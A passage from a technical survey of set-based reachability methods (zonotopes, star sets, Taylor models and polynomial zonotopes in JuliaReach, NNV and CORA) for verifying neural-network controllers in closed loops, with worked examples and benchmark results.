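Trapiello and colleagues claim that this slope makes the error term as small as possible, but Example B is a counterexample. Tanh is concave on [0.8, 1.2], so one can use the slope of the straight line between its endpoints, about 0.424. Their own formula for general smooth functions gives this slope. With it, the error term is only ±0.006, and the next state lies in about [0.123, 0.366]. The smaller slope does keep the output range of a single neuron at exactly [φ(l), φ(u)], so it is better if the next stage of the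 analysis uses only that range, but worse here if the next stage also uses the link to x.

### Order reduction

The order of a zonotope is its number of generators divided by its dimension, and each pass through a network raises it. The TORA controller has 300 hidden neurons and one output, so a single pass can add 300 generators to a one-dimensional set.

Tools limit this growth by order reduction. They keep the most important generators and enclose the sum of the others in a box, whose half-width in each coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of their entries in that coordinate. For example, the generators (0.2, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) fit in a box with half-widths 0.3 and 0.4. The box contains every point that the two generators can produce, so the result is sound. But its coordinates vary independently, so the reduced zonotope loses any dependency between coordinates that those generators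 represented. This is the wrapping effect again, limited to the generators in the box.

### The exchange between plant and network

The simplest way to connect a plant tool to a network tool is to enclose every set in a box before passing it from one to the other, but Schilling and colleagues note that the accumulated error quickly makes the result useless.

Exact conversion between Taylor models and zonotopes is usually impossible, because a Taylor model can describe curved sets, which a zonotope cannot, and a zonotope can have more generators than the Taylor model has variables. Schilling and colleagues found a kind of zonotope, which they call structured, that converts exactly to a Taylor model. In n dimensions it has 2n generators, n of them arbitrary and n parallel to the axes. The arbitrary generators become the linear terms of the polynomials, and the axis-parallel ones form a box,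 which becomes the remainder.

For a plant with n state variables and m control inputs, each control step of their algorithm goes as follows.

1. The plant tool returns a Taylor model of the state at the sampling time.
2. JuliaReach encloses this Taylor model in a structured zonotope. The linear terms give the first n generators. Interval bounds on the nonlinear terms, together with the remainder, give the box.
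3. A zonotope algorithm passes this set through the network, layer by layer, and returns a zonotope of control inputs.
4. Order reduction brings that zonotope down to 2m generators, so that it is structured.
5. JuliaReach converts it exactly into a Taylor model of the control inputs.
6. JuliaReach joins this Taylor model to the one from step 1, and the plant tool encloses the motion until the next sampling time.

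Schilling and colleagues illustrate step 2 with the polynomials 0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7 and 0.6x₂² + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.2, for x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The squares lie in [0, 1], so each quadratic term lies in [0, 0.6], an interval with centre 0.3 and radius 0.3. The resulting zonotope has centre (2, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). Its area is 4.84, while the smallest axis-aligned box around it has an area of 6.72.

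Step 6 uses the original Taylor model of the state, not the zonotope, so the state's polynomials stay unchanged and keep the nonlinear dependencies among the state variables. Only the network analysis loses these dependencies. It still uses the linear ones, which can make a large difference. For example, suppose x₁ = ζ and x₂ = −ζ + 0.1η, with ζ and η in [−1, 1], and the controller depends on x₁ + x₂. The zonotope gives a range of [−0.1, 0.1] for this sum, while a box gives [−2.1, 2.1].

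If there are several control inputs, the method preserves linear dependencies between them as far as the order reduction allows, but it loses the dependency between state and control. The control inputs get their own variables in the combined Taylor model, so the plant tool has to consider every state together with every control input. Reusing the state's variables would be sound only if the tool tracked which generator came from which variable, and the order reduction does not do that. Trapiello and colleagues also criticize the method for breaking the dependencies between the network's inputs and outputs.

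With a single state variable, the algorithm is therefore no better than intervals. In Example A, which we worked by hand, it is actually worse because the ReLU relaxation allows negative outputs.

| Enclosure after one step | Example A | Example B (about) |
|---|---|---|
| True set | [−1, 0] | [0.136, 0.366] |
| Intervals | [−2, 1] | [−0.034, 0.536] |
| Zonotope for the network, control independent of the state | [−2, 1.5] | [−0.034, 0.536] |
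| Zonotope with factors shared between state and control | [−1, 0.5] | [0.088, 0.414] |

### What the experiments found

Schilling and colleagues tested the algorithm on the problems of the 2021 competition and report that it was the first to analyse all of them. One was the unicycle, the car model mentioned earlier, with four state variables, two control inputs and a network of 500 hidden neurons. The car reaches its goal box only at the end of the 50 control steps, which leaves little room for error. Without splitting the initial set, the final enclosure slightly overshot the goal in only one of the four variables. With the set split into 24 boxes, the proof succeeded in 93 seconds.

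They compared JuliaReach with Sherlock, which fits a polynomial to the network and so can keep the dependency between state and control.

| Problem | State variables | Control inputs | Sherlock (seconds) | JuliaReach (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 2 | 526 | 93 |
| TORA | 4 | 1 | 30 | 2,040 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 | failed after 6 | 4 |
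| Airplane | 12 | 6 | failed after 169 | 29 |

Sherlock needed no splitting on the unicycle, but it had to repeat the analysis for each control input. Its enclosures grew without limit on the double pendulum and the airplane. JuliaReach did much worse on TORA, where its zonotopes were so coarse that the initial set needed heavy splitting. The last four rows compare only speed and tightness, because Sherlock required a ReLU on the output layer and the controllers altered to meet this requirement no longer satisfied the original properties.

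These results do not show how much of the accuracy comes from the conversion between zonotopes and Taylor models, because the same plant and network algorithms were not also run with a cruder conversion. The closest comparison is with NNV, which treats the plant tool as a black box. On the unicycle, NNV's enclosures grew quickly and it ran out of memory. However, NNV also used a different plant tool and different sets for the network, so the conversion may not be the only cause.

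### The current tool

The 2026 version still uses this algorithm. In the competition, the developers use TMJets for the plant and DeepZ, a zonotope method published in 2018, for the network. Users must choose a method for each and, according to the *Solvers* page of JuliaReach's documentation, can also replace the method that reassembles the sets between them.

TMJets has three accuracy parameters: an error tolerance (abstol) and the highest powers of time (orderT) and of the initial state (orderQ) that the polynomials may contain. The coefficients are intervals, which the program rounds outwards so that they always contain the exact values. This protects against rounding errors but not against programming errors like the one that Qian and Platzer found.

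In the 2026 competition, every TMJets setting that Sasaki and colleagues list has orderQ = 1. The polynomials are therefore linear in the initial state, and the remainder and the interval coefficients have to cover all the curvature. Step 2 of the exchange discards little in these runs because the polynomials have no nonlinear terms. The settings are also much coarser than in the original experiments. For the unicycle, the tolerance rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1, and the order in time was 3, whereas the earlier run used Taylor models of order 10. JuliaReach still proved the property, with 21 boxes. One reason is that it now evaluates the last Taylor model at exactly ten seconds instead of over the whole final time interval.

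A proof can also fail when the tool checks the property. In JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* example, a spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 plus about 0.002 times the distance to its target. JuliaReach puts each enclosure in a box and compares the highest speed in the box with the lowest limit, even if no single state has both. The proof succeeds for starting velocities of up to 0.14 in each direction, but JuliaReach returns "unknown" for the competition's range of up to 0.28. In the larger range, the fastest starting state closest to the target is already within about 0.007 of the limit, so even a slight overestimate makes the proof fail.

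In 2026 the developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code. The time for the TORA safety proof, for example, fell from 232 seconds to 66. Some of this gain may be recovered speed that was lost to the compiler changes. The verdicts stayed essentially the same.

### Symbolic zonotopes

Trapiello and colleagues give every factor a permanent label, which preserves the dependency that JuliaReach loses. If two sets both contain the factor s₁, the program adds or subtracts the generators for s₁ before computing any range, so the shared parts can cancel. The network's output is a linear expression in the state's labels, plus new labels for the neurons' errors. The plant's update rule combines this expression with the state, as in the last row of the table for Examples A and B.

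A nonlinear plant needs relaxations too. For a product, the program keeps the linear terms and encloses the rest with a new label. For example, (1 + s₁)² is 1 + 2s₁ + s₁². Since s₁² lies in [0, 1], the program replaces it with 0.5 + 0.5s₂, which gives 1.5 + 2s₁ + 0.5s₂. Order reduction now merges the least important labels into new ones and leaves the others intact, so the important dependencies can last for many control steps. All the closed-loop experiments allow 200 labels.

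Labels also help when the plant takes several short steps while the control input stays the same. Suppose the plant's rule is x → −x + u, and both the starting state and u lie in [−1, 1]. After two steps with the same u, the state returns to its starting value. Unlabelled sets give [−2, 2] after one step and [−3, 3] after two, but labelled sets give [−1, 1] after two because the two copies of u cancel.

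The symbolic method proved the TORA safety property without splitting in 1.5 seconds, for 20,000 plant steps of 0.001 seconds. JuliaReach took 2,040 seconds, but it enclosed the solutions of the differential equation at all times, while the symbolic method used Euler's rule for the plant and did not bound the error. The choice of step can reverse the verdict. With an Euler step of one second, the TORA loop became unstable and definitely violated the property after three seconds.

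The labels of the initial set also show where splitting would help. At any time the enclosure has the form c + Rs + Ge, where s contains the initial labels and e the labels added for errors and disturbances. If the enclosure violates the property, the program splits the initial label whose generator has grown most in proportion to its original length. If G is small, little of the enclosure comes from the added labels, and if the property still fails, further splitting is unlikely to help. The method could not solve one double-pendulum problem in a single run, but this procedure found a proof with 20 pieces in about five seconds.

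Trapiello and colleagues also tried quadratic expressions in place of linear ones. If neither side of an unstable neuron's range is more than twice as long as the other, this cuts the ReLU error term to at most three eighths of its linear size. In Example A, the error falls from ±0.25 to ±0.0625, and the next state lies in [−1.125, 0.125]. This interval is narrower than [−1, 0.5], although its lower end is slightly worse. However, the number of terms grows much faster, because each layer squares expressions that may already contain squares.

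## Star sets for ReLU controllers: NNV

Star sets allow linear inequalities between their factors, so they can express the fact that a ReLU neuron never returns a negative number. Zonotopes cannot express this because each of their factors varies independently between −1 and 1. NNV, a MATLAB toolbox from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets to analyse neural networks and the control loops that contain them.

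### Mapping and cutting a star set

A star set is the set of all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose factors αⱼ satisfy the linear inequalities Cα ≤ d, where C is a matrix and d is a vector. If the only inequalities are −1 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1, the star is a zonotope. Every bounded polyhedron is also a star, with c = 0, the unit vectors as the v's, and the polyhedron's own inequalities as the constraints on α.

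Analysing a ReLU network exactly takes two operations, and both are easy with stars. The first is the map Wx + b, which a layer applies before its activation function. It turns the centre into Wc + b and each vector into Wvⱼ, and leaves the inequalities alone. The second is a cut, which keeps only the points with h·x ≤ g. Substituting the expression for x gives

(h·v₁)α₁ + … + (h·vₘ)αₘ ≤ g − h·c,

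which is one more linear inequality on the factors. The centre and the vectors stay the same. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same division of labour for star sets, where the map changes only the vectors and the cut changes only the inequalities.

For example, intersecting the square [−1, 1]² with the half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 leaves a triangle. No zonotope has this shape, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. A star set can represent the triangle by adding only the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 to the square's constraints.

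Polyhedra in their usual form, a list of inequalities on x, are just as easy to cut as stars but much harder to map. If a layer reduces 20 values to one, the program has to work out new inequalities, often by listing the corners first, and a box in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but more than a million corners. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that the exact star algorithm was over 70 times faster than the NNV team's earlier polyhedron method on a standard set of networks. Both methods split sets the same way, so most of the speedup probably comes from the representation.

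Finding the range of a coordinate takes more work for a star than for a zonotope, where one just adds up absolute values. A star requires solving a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Solvers do this quickly, but a network analysis may need two such programs for every neuron.

### The exact algorithm

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues introduced the star algorithms for neural networks in 2019. The exact one treats each layer as follows.

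1. It applies the layer's weights and constants to the star.
2. For the first neuron, it finds the range [l, u] of the input z.
3. If l ≥ 0, it leaves the star as it is. If u ≤ 0, it sets the neuron's entry to 0 in the centre and in every vector.
4. If l < 0 < u, it cuts the star in two. The part with z ≥ 0 stays as it is, and in the part with z ≤ 0 the neuron's entry becomes 0.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for the next neuron, on every star it now has.

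Every step is exact, so the union of the final stars equals the network's output set. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) adapts the approach to other piecewise linear activation functions.

In Example A, x lies in [−1, 1] and the algorithm cuts this interval at 0. On the positive part, ReLU(x) = x, so the next state is x − x = 0. On the negative part, ReLU(x) = 0, so the next state is x, which lies in [−1, 0]. The union of the two stars is [−1, 0], the true set. No state is now positive, so the neuron is inactive and later steps need no cuts.

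With n unstable neurons, the algorithm can produce up to 2ⁿ stars. For example, two neurons that compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) on the square [−1, 1]² produce four. The number is often smaller because the signs of different neurons' inputs are related. Suppose a controller uses two neurons to compute u = −x as −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. The first neuron splits the set at 0. The second neuron's input is never positive on the half with x ≥ 0 and never negative on the other half, so it causes no further split and the algorithm produces two stars.

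Even in larger networks, the number of stars can stay far below the worst case. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, ran the exact algorithm on all of them for several safety properties. For one property, the number of stars ranged from 88 to 70,631, and the run time from about two seconds to about 400. The worst case is 2³⁰⁰ stars, so even 70,631 is a tiny fraction of it, but run times are hard to predict because they vary so much.

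NNV saves time by avoiding linear programs where it can. It first estimates each neuron's input range from the ranges of the individual factors, ignoring the inequalities that connect them. If the estimated range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron is stable and needs no linear program. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) uses the same approach for image networks, with images in place of the centre and the vectors. It computes exact ranges only for the pixels where a split may occur.

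The two halves of a split do not affect each other, so different processor cores can work on different stars. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of stars, so 64 cores offset the growth from only six more neurons.

The exact algorithm can also return every input that violates a property. The input and output stars use the same factors, so the factor values that produce a point in an output star also identify the inputs that lead to it. If an output star overlaps the unsafe set, the program adds the unsafe set's inequalities to the star's constraints. It then obtains exactly the inputs that lead to a violation by inserting the factor values that satisfy all of these constraints into the input star.

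### The triangle relaxation

The approximate algorithm never splits. For each unstable neuron it adds one new factor y, which stands for the neuron's output, and three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These constraints describe the triangle in the plane of z and y with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU over [l, u]. The zonotope relaxation from the previous section uses a parallelogram with the same upper edge and a lower edge parallel to it, which has twice the triangle's area. The algorithm returns a single star with one extra factor per unstable neuron.

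In Example A, the inequalities are y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2, and the next state is x − y. The second inequality gives x − y ≤ 0. The third gives x − y ≥ (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1. The enclosure is therefore [−1, 0], which is exact. The zonotope gave [−1, 0.5] because its lower bound, y ≥ 0.5x, allows an output of 0.5 at x = 1, where the true output is 1. The inequality y ≥ x rules that output out.

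Example A also shows that the quick estimates can be too loose. After the first step the state is x − y, with x in [−1, 1] and y in [0, 1]. The individual ranges give [−2, 1], so the neuron looks unstable, and only a linear program shows that the state cannot be positive.

More generally, for a single neuron whose input ranges over [l, u], the triangle gives the exact range of any linear expression in z and ReLU(z). This is because a linear expression reaches its maximum and minimum over the triangle at corners, and all three corners lie on the graph of ReLU. With several neurons this no longer holds, because each neuron has its own triangle. For the two-neuron controller u = −x, the true next state is always 0. But at x = 0 the triangles allow both ReLU outputs to vary independently between 0 and 0.5, so they allow the next state x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) to be anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5].

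| Enclosure after one step, from [−1, 1] | Example A | u = −x with two neurons |
|---|---|---|
| True set | [−1, 0] | 0 |
| Intervals | [−2, 1] | [−2, 2] |
| Zonotope, factors shared between state and control | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Star with triangles, factors shared | [−1, 0] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Exact stars, factors shared | [−1, 0] (two stars) | 0 (two stars) |
| Exact stars, control independent of the state | [−2, 1] | [−2, 2] |

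On the ACAS Xu networks, the approximate algorithm proved fewer networks safe than the exact algorithm but was much faster. For the same property, the exact algorithm proved 42 of the 45 networks safe and found violations in the other three, taking 1,371 seconds in total. The approximate algorithm proved 29 safe in 52 seconds, and NNV's zonotope method proved two safe in three seconds.

Sigmoid and tanh have curved graphs, so a union of finitely many stars cannot match them exactly, and NNV offers only approximate analysis for them. The resulting bounds can still be tight. In Example B, tanh bends downwards on [0.8, 1.2], so it lies above the straight line between its endpoints and below the tangents at both ends. These three inequalities bound the next state x − tanh(x) to about [0.136, 0.366], which is again the exact range, because the extreme states occur at the endpoints, where the lines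 touch the curve. The bounds are also exact at every later step, so the method proves that the state stays positive, which the zonotope could not do beyond the first step.

### Closing the loop

The last row of the table shows that the state and the control have to share their factors even when the output set is exact.

With a linear plant this is easy. Suppose the plant follows the rule x → Ax + Bu. Let the state be c + Vα, where the columns of V are the star's vectors, and let the network analysis return the control p + Qα + Ry, where y contains the new factors. The next state is then

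(Ac + Bp) + (AV + BQ)α + BRy,

with the inequalities that the network analysis has collected for α and y. This is again a star, and it pairs each state only with controls that the network analysis allows for that state. If the network analysis is exact, so is the next set.

In the exact version of the loop, any star can split again at every control step. The approximate version, as Tran and colleagues describe it in the 2020 paper, encloses all the stars in one box after every control step. This keeps the amount of work steady and preserves the dependency between state and control within each step, but it discards the dependencies among the state variables between steps. The box loses no precision in Examples A and B, which have only one state variable. It would bring back the whole wrapping effect, a factor of √2 per step, with the plant that rotates the state by 45 degrees.

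A nonlinear differential equation does not map a star to another star, so for nonlinear plants NNV uses CORA, a toolbox that encloses the plant's motion with zonotopes. A zonotope cannot represent the star's inequalities, so the set of states has to grow to a symmetric shape. CORA also receives the states and the controls as two separate sets, which loses the dependency between them, as in JuliaReach. For Example A, losing this dependency would again give the result in the last row of the table, even if the network analysis were perfect.

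### Cruise control and braking

Tran and colleagues tested the loop analysis in 2020 on an early version of the competition's cruise-control problem, with the same safe distance, time limit and control step. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. The lead car starts between positions 90 and 92 and brakes with a commanded acceleration of −5 m/s². The controlled car starts between positions 30 and 31 at a speed of 30 to 30.5 m/s. They analysed the lead car's starting speeds from 24 to 30 m/s in slices of 1 m/s.

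They used two models of the plant, a linear one in discrete time and a nonlinear one in continuous time that adds a small friction term. With the linear model, the approximate algorithm proved the loop safe for starting speeds from 27 to 30 m/s, in under ten seconds per slice. It reported the three slices with lower starting speeds as unsafe, in 18 or 19 seconds each. When an enclosure touched the unsafe set, NNV simulated 1,000 random starting states to look for a real violation.

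With the nonlinear model, every slice was unsafe, including those that were safe before, and each took about 280 to 370 seconds. Tran and colleagues call the unsafe results surprising and attribute them to the friction, since they had trained the controller on the linear model. They warn that controllers trained in simulation may fail on real systems.

The warning is reasonable, but the friction seems too small to explain the result. At 30 m/s it changes a car's acceleration by about 0.045 m/s², which shifts the car's position by less than 0.6 metres over five seconds. A lead car that starts 2 m/s slower falls ten metres further back in the same time, and the linear loop tolerated that. Unless the controller is very sensitive to small changes, some other difference between the two models probably contributed.

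The closed-loop star algorithms come from *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (Tran, Cai et al., 2019), which applied them to an emergency braking system. The paper searches step by step, rather than testing one initial set, for a critical initial condition beyond which the analysis can no longer establish safety. An engineer can then see where the controller is known to work, which is often more useful than a single verdict. The slices in the cruise-control experiment similarly give a boundary, near 27 m/s for the linear model. The NNV team had also used polyhedra for closed-loop analysis, but found that the enclosures could become very loose, because a polyhedron of controls does not record which states produced which controls.

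### Later versions of NNV

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, extended NNV to differential equations whose right-hand side is a neural network. The extension still uses stars for linear equations, now in continuous time. For nonlinear ones it uses CORA's zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes, and CORA can set the accuracy parameters automatically. A control loop whose plant is such a learned equation is a special case. NNV repeats the controller and the plant in sequence for each control step and analyses the result as one long chain of layers.

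NNV also gained the relaxed star, a looser star method that needs less computation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) states that the relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact set. A parameter controls how much the relaxed star may grow, and when it is 0, the relaxed star equals the approximate star.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how NNV's developers combine these methods to analyse a network without a plant. NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a violation. It then tries up to three methods in order: the relaxed star, a tighter approximate method that first filters the neurons using zonotopes, and, where possible, the exact algorithm. It stops as soon as one of them proves the property, which avoids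 running the slow exact algorithm on easy problems.

For large networks, NNV now offers an alternative method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled data to calibrate its bounds statistically. This method gives only probabilistic guarantees, so it is not sound in the sense used here. A second tool in the same competition, nnenum from Stony Brook University, also uses star sets and combines them with several coarser abstractions.

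### Constrained zonotopes

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose factors also satisfy a set of linear equations, Aξ = b. It is a special case of a star set, but constrained zonotopes can describe every bounded polyhedron, so in practice they are as expressive as star sets. An inequality can be written as an equation by adding a factor that acts as a slack variable.

*Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) adapts both star algorithms to constrained zonotopes. In the triangle relaxation, each unstable neuron adds four factors and three equations, whereas a star needs one factor and three inequalities. Existing order-reduction methods for constrained zonotopes can limit this growth without replacing the set with a box. Zhang and Xu prove that the next reachable set is exact if the plant is linear, the network analysis is exact,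 and state and control share their factors. Checking whether a constrained zonotope touches an unsafe set takes one linear program, so the exact method needs one for every piece at every step, while the triangle version needs one per step.

Their main test used a double integrator with a small ReLU controller, run for five control steps. The plant's state is a position and a speed, and its control input is an acceleration. They measured each method's error as how much larger its last set was than the exact one, as a fraction of the exact set's size.

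| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained zonotopes, exact | 1.214 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes with triangles | 0.320 | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP | 0.031 | 330 |
| Reach-LP with splitting | 0.891 | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP with splitting | 2,048.89 | 11 |

Reach-LP bounds the network by linear functions, and Reach-SDP uses semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding form of optimization. For this small controller, exact analysis took about as long as Reach-LP with splitting, whose error was 19. The comparison doesn't include NNV, so we can't use it to judge whether constrained zonotopes have any advantage over stars. It also provides little evidence about longer runs, where the number of exact pieces can grow at every step.

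For nonlinear update rules, Zhang and Xu keep dependency between the state and the control that NNV discards when it hands over to CORA. They linearize the rule around a point and enclose the linearization error in another constrained zonotope with new factors. The linear part keeps the state's factors, so it can still cancel against the control, and only the dependency in the error term is lost. However, they tested this on just two steps of a discrete-time oscillator with two state variables, and they did not bound the difference between a discrete-time model and a continuous plant.

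### All the pieces in one object

The exact algorithms described so far return a list of sets. A hybrid zonotope stores the whole list in one expression by including factors that are either −1 or 1.

In Example A, one such binary factor b is enough. Let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be ordinary factors between −1 and 1, and write

x = (ξ₁ + ξ₂)/2 and ReLU(x) = (ξ₂ + 1)/2, with ξ₂ ≤ b ≤ ξ₁.

If b = 1, then ξ₁ must be 1, so x and ReLU(x) are equal and lie in [0, 1]. If b = −1, then ξ₂ must be −1, so ReLU(x) is 0 and x lies in [−1, 0]. The two values of b give the two stars of the exact algorithm. The next state, x − ReLU(x), is (ξ₁ − 1)/2, which lies in [−1, 0].

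Now suppose b can take any value between −1 and 1. The condition reduces to ξ₂ ≤ ξ₁, which gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, the upper edge of the triangle. The other two edges follow from the ranges of ξ₁ and ξ₂. A program can therefore switch any neuron from exact to approximate treatment by letting its binary factor vary continuously.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses this switch for controllers with memory. A recurrent network carries hidden values from one control step to the next, so its output depends on past states as well as the current one. The hidden values and the current state all depend on the same initial state, and the analysis would lose that connection if it treated them as independent. Zhang and Xu join the sets by matching the equations they have in common, so that every combination comes from a single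 initial state.

The result is a set of pairs, each consisting of an initial state and the state it leads to after t steps. Restricting the first entry to the initial set gives the states the loop can reach after t steps. The same pairs also give the initial states that lead to an unsafe set, if one restricts the second entry to that set.

Each unstable neuron adds four ordinary factors, one binary factor and three equations, so the description grows only linearly with the number of unstable neurons. However, checking whether the set touches an unsafe set requires solving a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some variables must be integers, and in the worst case the solver may still have to try exponentially many combinations of their values.

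Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of binary factors. Their program uses CROWN, a fast method based on linear bounds, to find the input range [l, u] of every unstable neuron in all layers and time steps. It then ranks these neurons by the area of their triangles, −lu/2. It keeps the neurons with the largest triangles exact, up to the limit, and uses triangles for the rest. Raising the limit never makes the enclosure larger, and the set is exact if the limit covers all the unstable neurons. Loose ranges can waste a binary factor by making a stable neuron look unstable, but they don't make the exact version less exact.

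The area is only a rule of thumb, since a neuron with a large triangle may have little influence on the output. Zhang and Xu note that other rankings would fit the same scheme.

Their example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and two control forces. A four-unit recurrent network models the plant, and an eight-unit one imitates a slower controller. Nine neurons were unstable at the fifth time step, so a limit of nine gave the exact set, while a limit of two gave a larger enclosure. They also computed all the initial states from which the loop enters a chosen unsafe box at the fifth step.

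These results hold only for the two trained networks. Zhang and Xu fitted the plant network to randomly generated sequences of states and inputs, and they do not bound the error between its predictions and the carts' real motion. With such a bound, the analysis could add the error to the set at every step, as with the discrete-time models discussed earlier.

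## Polynomial zonotopes for plant and network: CORA

JuliaReach and NNV convert their sets from one shape to another at every control step, which loses the dependency between state and control. CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, avoids the conversion by using polynomial zonotopes for both the plant and the network. Unlike zonotopes and single star sets, polynomial zonotopes can be curved.

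### Powers and products of factors

A polynomial zonotope is the set of all points

c + m₁g₁ + … + m_h g_h + β₁r₁ + … + β_q r_q.

Here c is the centre, and the fixed vectors g and r are the generators. Each m is a product of powers of the factors α₁, α₂ and so on, for example α₁³α₂. All the α's and β's range from −1 to 1. The α's are called dependent factors because one α can appear in many terms, and the β's are called independent because each multiplies only one generator. If every m is a single α to the first power, the set is an ordinary zonotope.

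For a curved example in the plane, let the generator (1, 0) have the factor α and the generator (0, 1) the factor α². The points (α, α²) trace a parabolic arc from (−1, 1) through the origin to (1, 1). Adding the independent generator (0, 0.1) thickens the arc into a band. The band contains (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint (0, 1), so it is not convex. The smallest convex set around it has more than four times its area, so no single star set could enclose it tightly.

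Applying a polynomial map to a polynomial zonotope gives another polynomial zonotope, because sums and products of polynomials in the factors are still polynomials in the factors. For example, if x = 1 + α, then x² = 1 + 2α + α². A polynomial zonotope keeps the α² term and its link to α, while the symbolic zonotopes described earlier have to replace α² with a new label, which breaks that link.

The drawback is that the number of terms grows quickly. Applying a quadratic function to a set with 20 dependent generators can produce 230 terms, and a polynomial of degree 5 can produce more than 50,000. To limit this growth, CORA's original network algorithm treats the independent factors less exactly. It replaces a product such as αβ with a new independent factor, and β² with 0.5 + 0.5β′, where β′ is also new. Both replacements are sound because the new expressions cover the same ranges.

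### Fitting a polynomial to each neuron

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) replaces each neuron's activation function φ with a quadratic polynomial and a bound on the error. The algorithm treats each layer as follows.

1. It applies the layer's weights and constants, which is exact.
2. It bounds each neuron's input by an interval [l, u].
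3. It fits a polynomial g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ to φ on that interval.
4. It evaluates g on the polynomial zonotope of the neuron's input.
5. It bounds the error φ(x) − g(x) on [l, u] and adds this range to the output as an independent generator, shifting the centre if the range isn't symmetric about 0.
6. If the set has too many generators, it encloses the least important ones in a simpler set, as with ordinary zonotopes.

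In step 2, the algorithm bounds each term of the polynomial separately, because computing the exact range of a polynomial in many factors would take too long to do for every neuron. The product of the factors in a term lies between 0 and 1 if all their exponents are even, and between −1 and 1 otherwise.

For an unstable ReLU neuron, one option in step 3 is a parabola that touches 0 at the left end of the range and reaches u at the right end. The conditions g(l) = 0, g′(l) = 0 and g(u) = u give

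g(x) = u(x − l)²/(u − l)².

Another option, regression, chooses the coefficients that minimize the average squared error at evenly spaced sample points in [l, u]. Kochdumper and colleagues use ten points. Either way, the error bound in step 5 is exact for ReLU. The error is quadratic on each side of 0, so its extremes lie at l, 0, u or a point where its slope is zero.

In Example A, the range is [−1, 1] and the parabola is 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25, with an error between −0.25 and 0. The best quadratic fit is x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16, with an error of at most 1/16 in either direction.

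| Fit to ReLU on [−1, 1] | Width of the error band | Next state in Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in the zonotope method | 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] |
| Parabola from the three conditions | 0.25 | [−1, 0.25] |
| Regression with ten points (about) | 0.147 | [−1.073, 0.147] |
| Best quadratic fit | 0.125 | [−1.125, 0.125] |

The parabola's error band is twice as wide as the best fit's, but the range of the next state has the same width, 1.25, and an exact lower end. Minimizing the error at the neuron therefore doesn't guarantee the tightest result for the loop. Kochdumper and colleagues observed that the parabola usually gives tighter output sets for ReLU networks than regression.

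The next states in the table are exact ranges of the enclosures. The term-by-term rule from step 2 treats x and x² as if they varied independently, which raises the upper end to 0.5 for both the parabola and the best fit. The set itself is tighter than the zonotope, but the rule loses this tightness when it bounds the next neuron's input.

The parabola is also a poor choice for lopsided ranges. On [−1, 9], its error band is about 1.9 wide, compared with 0.9 for the linear fit. The algorithm can compute several fits and keep the one with the smallest error.

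For sigmoid and tanh, a quadratic fit can also come from the Taylor expansion at the midpoint x* of the range:

g(x) = φ(x*) + φ′(x*)(x − x*) + φ″(x*)(x − x*)²/2.

If s = sigmoid(x), the derivatives are φ′ = s(1 − s) and φ″ = s(1 − s)(1 − 2s). If t = tanh(x), they are φ′ = 1 − t² and φ″ = −2t(1 − t²). Regression usually did better than this expansion in the experiments.

There is no simple formula for the extremes of these fits' error, so the algorithm samples the error at evenly spaced points. The slope of sigmoid lies between 0 and 0.25 and that of tanh between 0 and 1, which limits how much the error can change between two samples. The algorithm spaces the samples closely enough that this change is at most a chosen margin, 0.001 in the experiments, and widens the error bound by that margin.

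### The same factors in state and control

The network's output set contains the same dependent factors as the state set, so CORA can combine the two without losing the dependency between them. In each control step, CORA passes the state set through the network, joins the output set to the state set by matching the factors, and treats the control as an extra state variable. It then encloses the plant's motion, keeping the quadratic terms if the plant is nonlinear, and drops the control variable.

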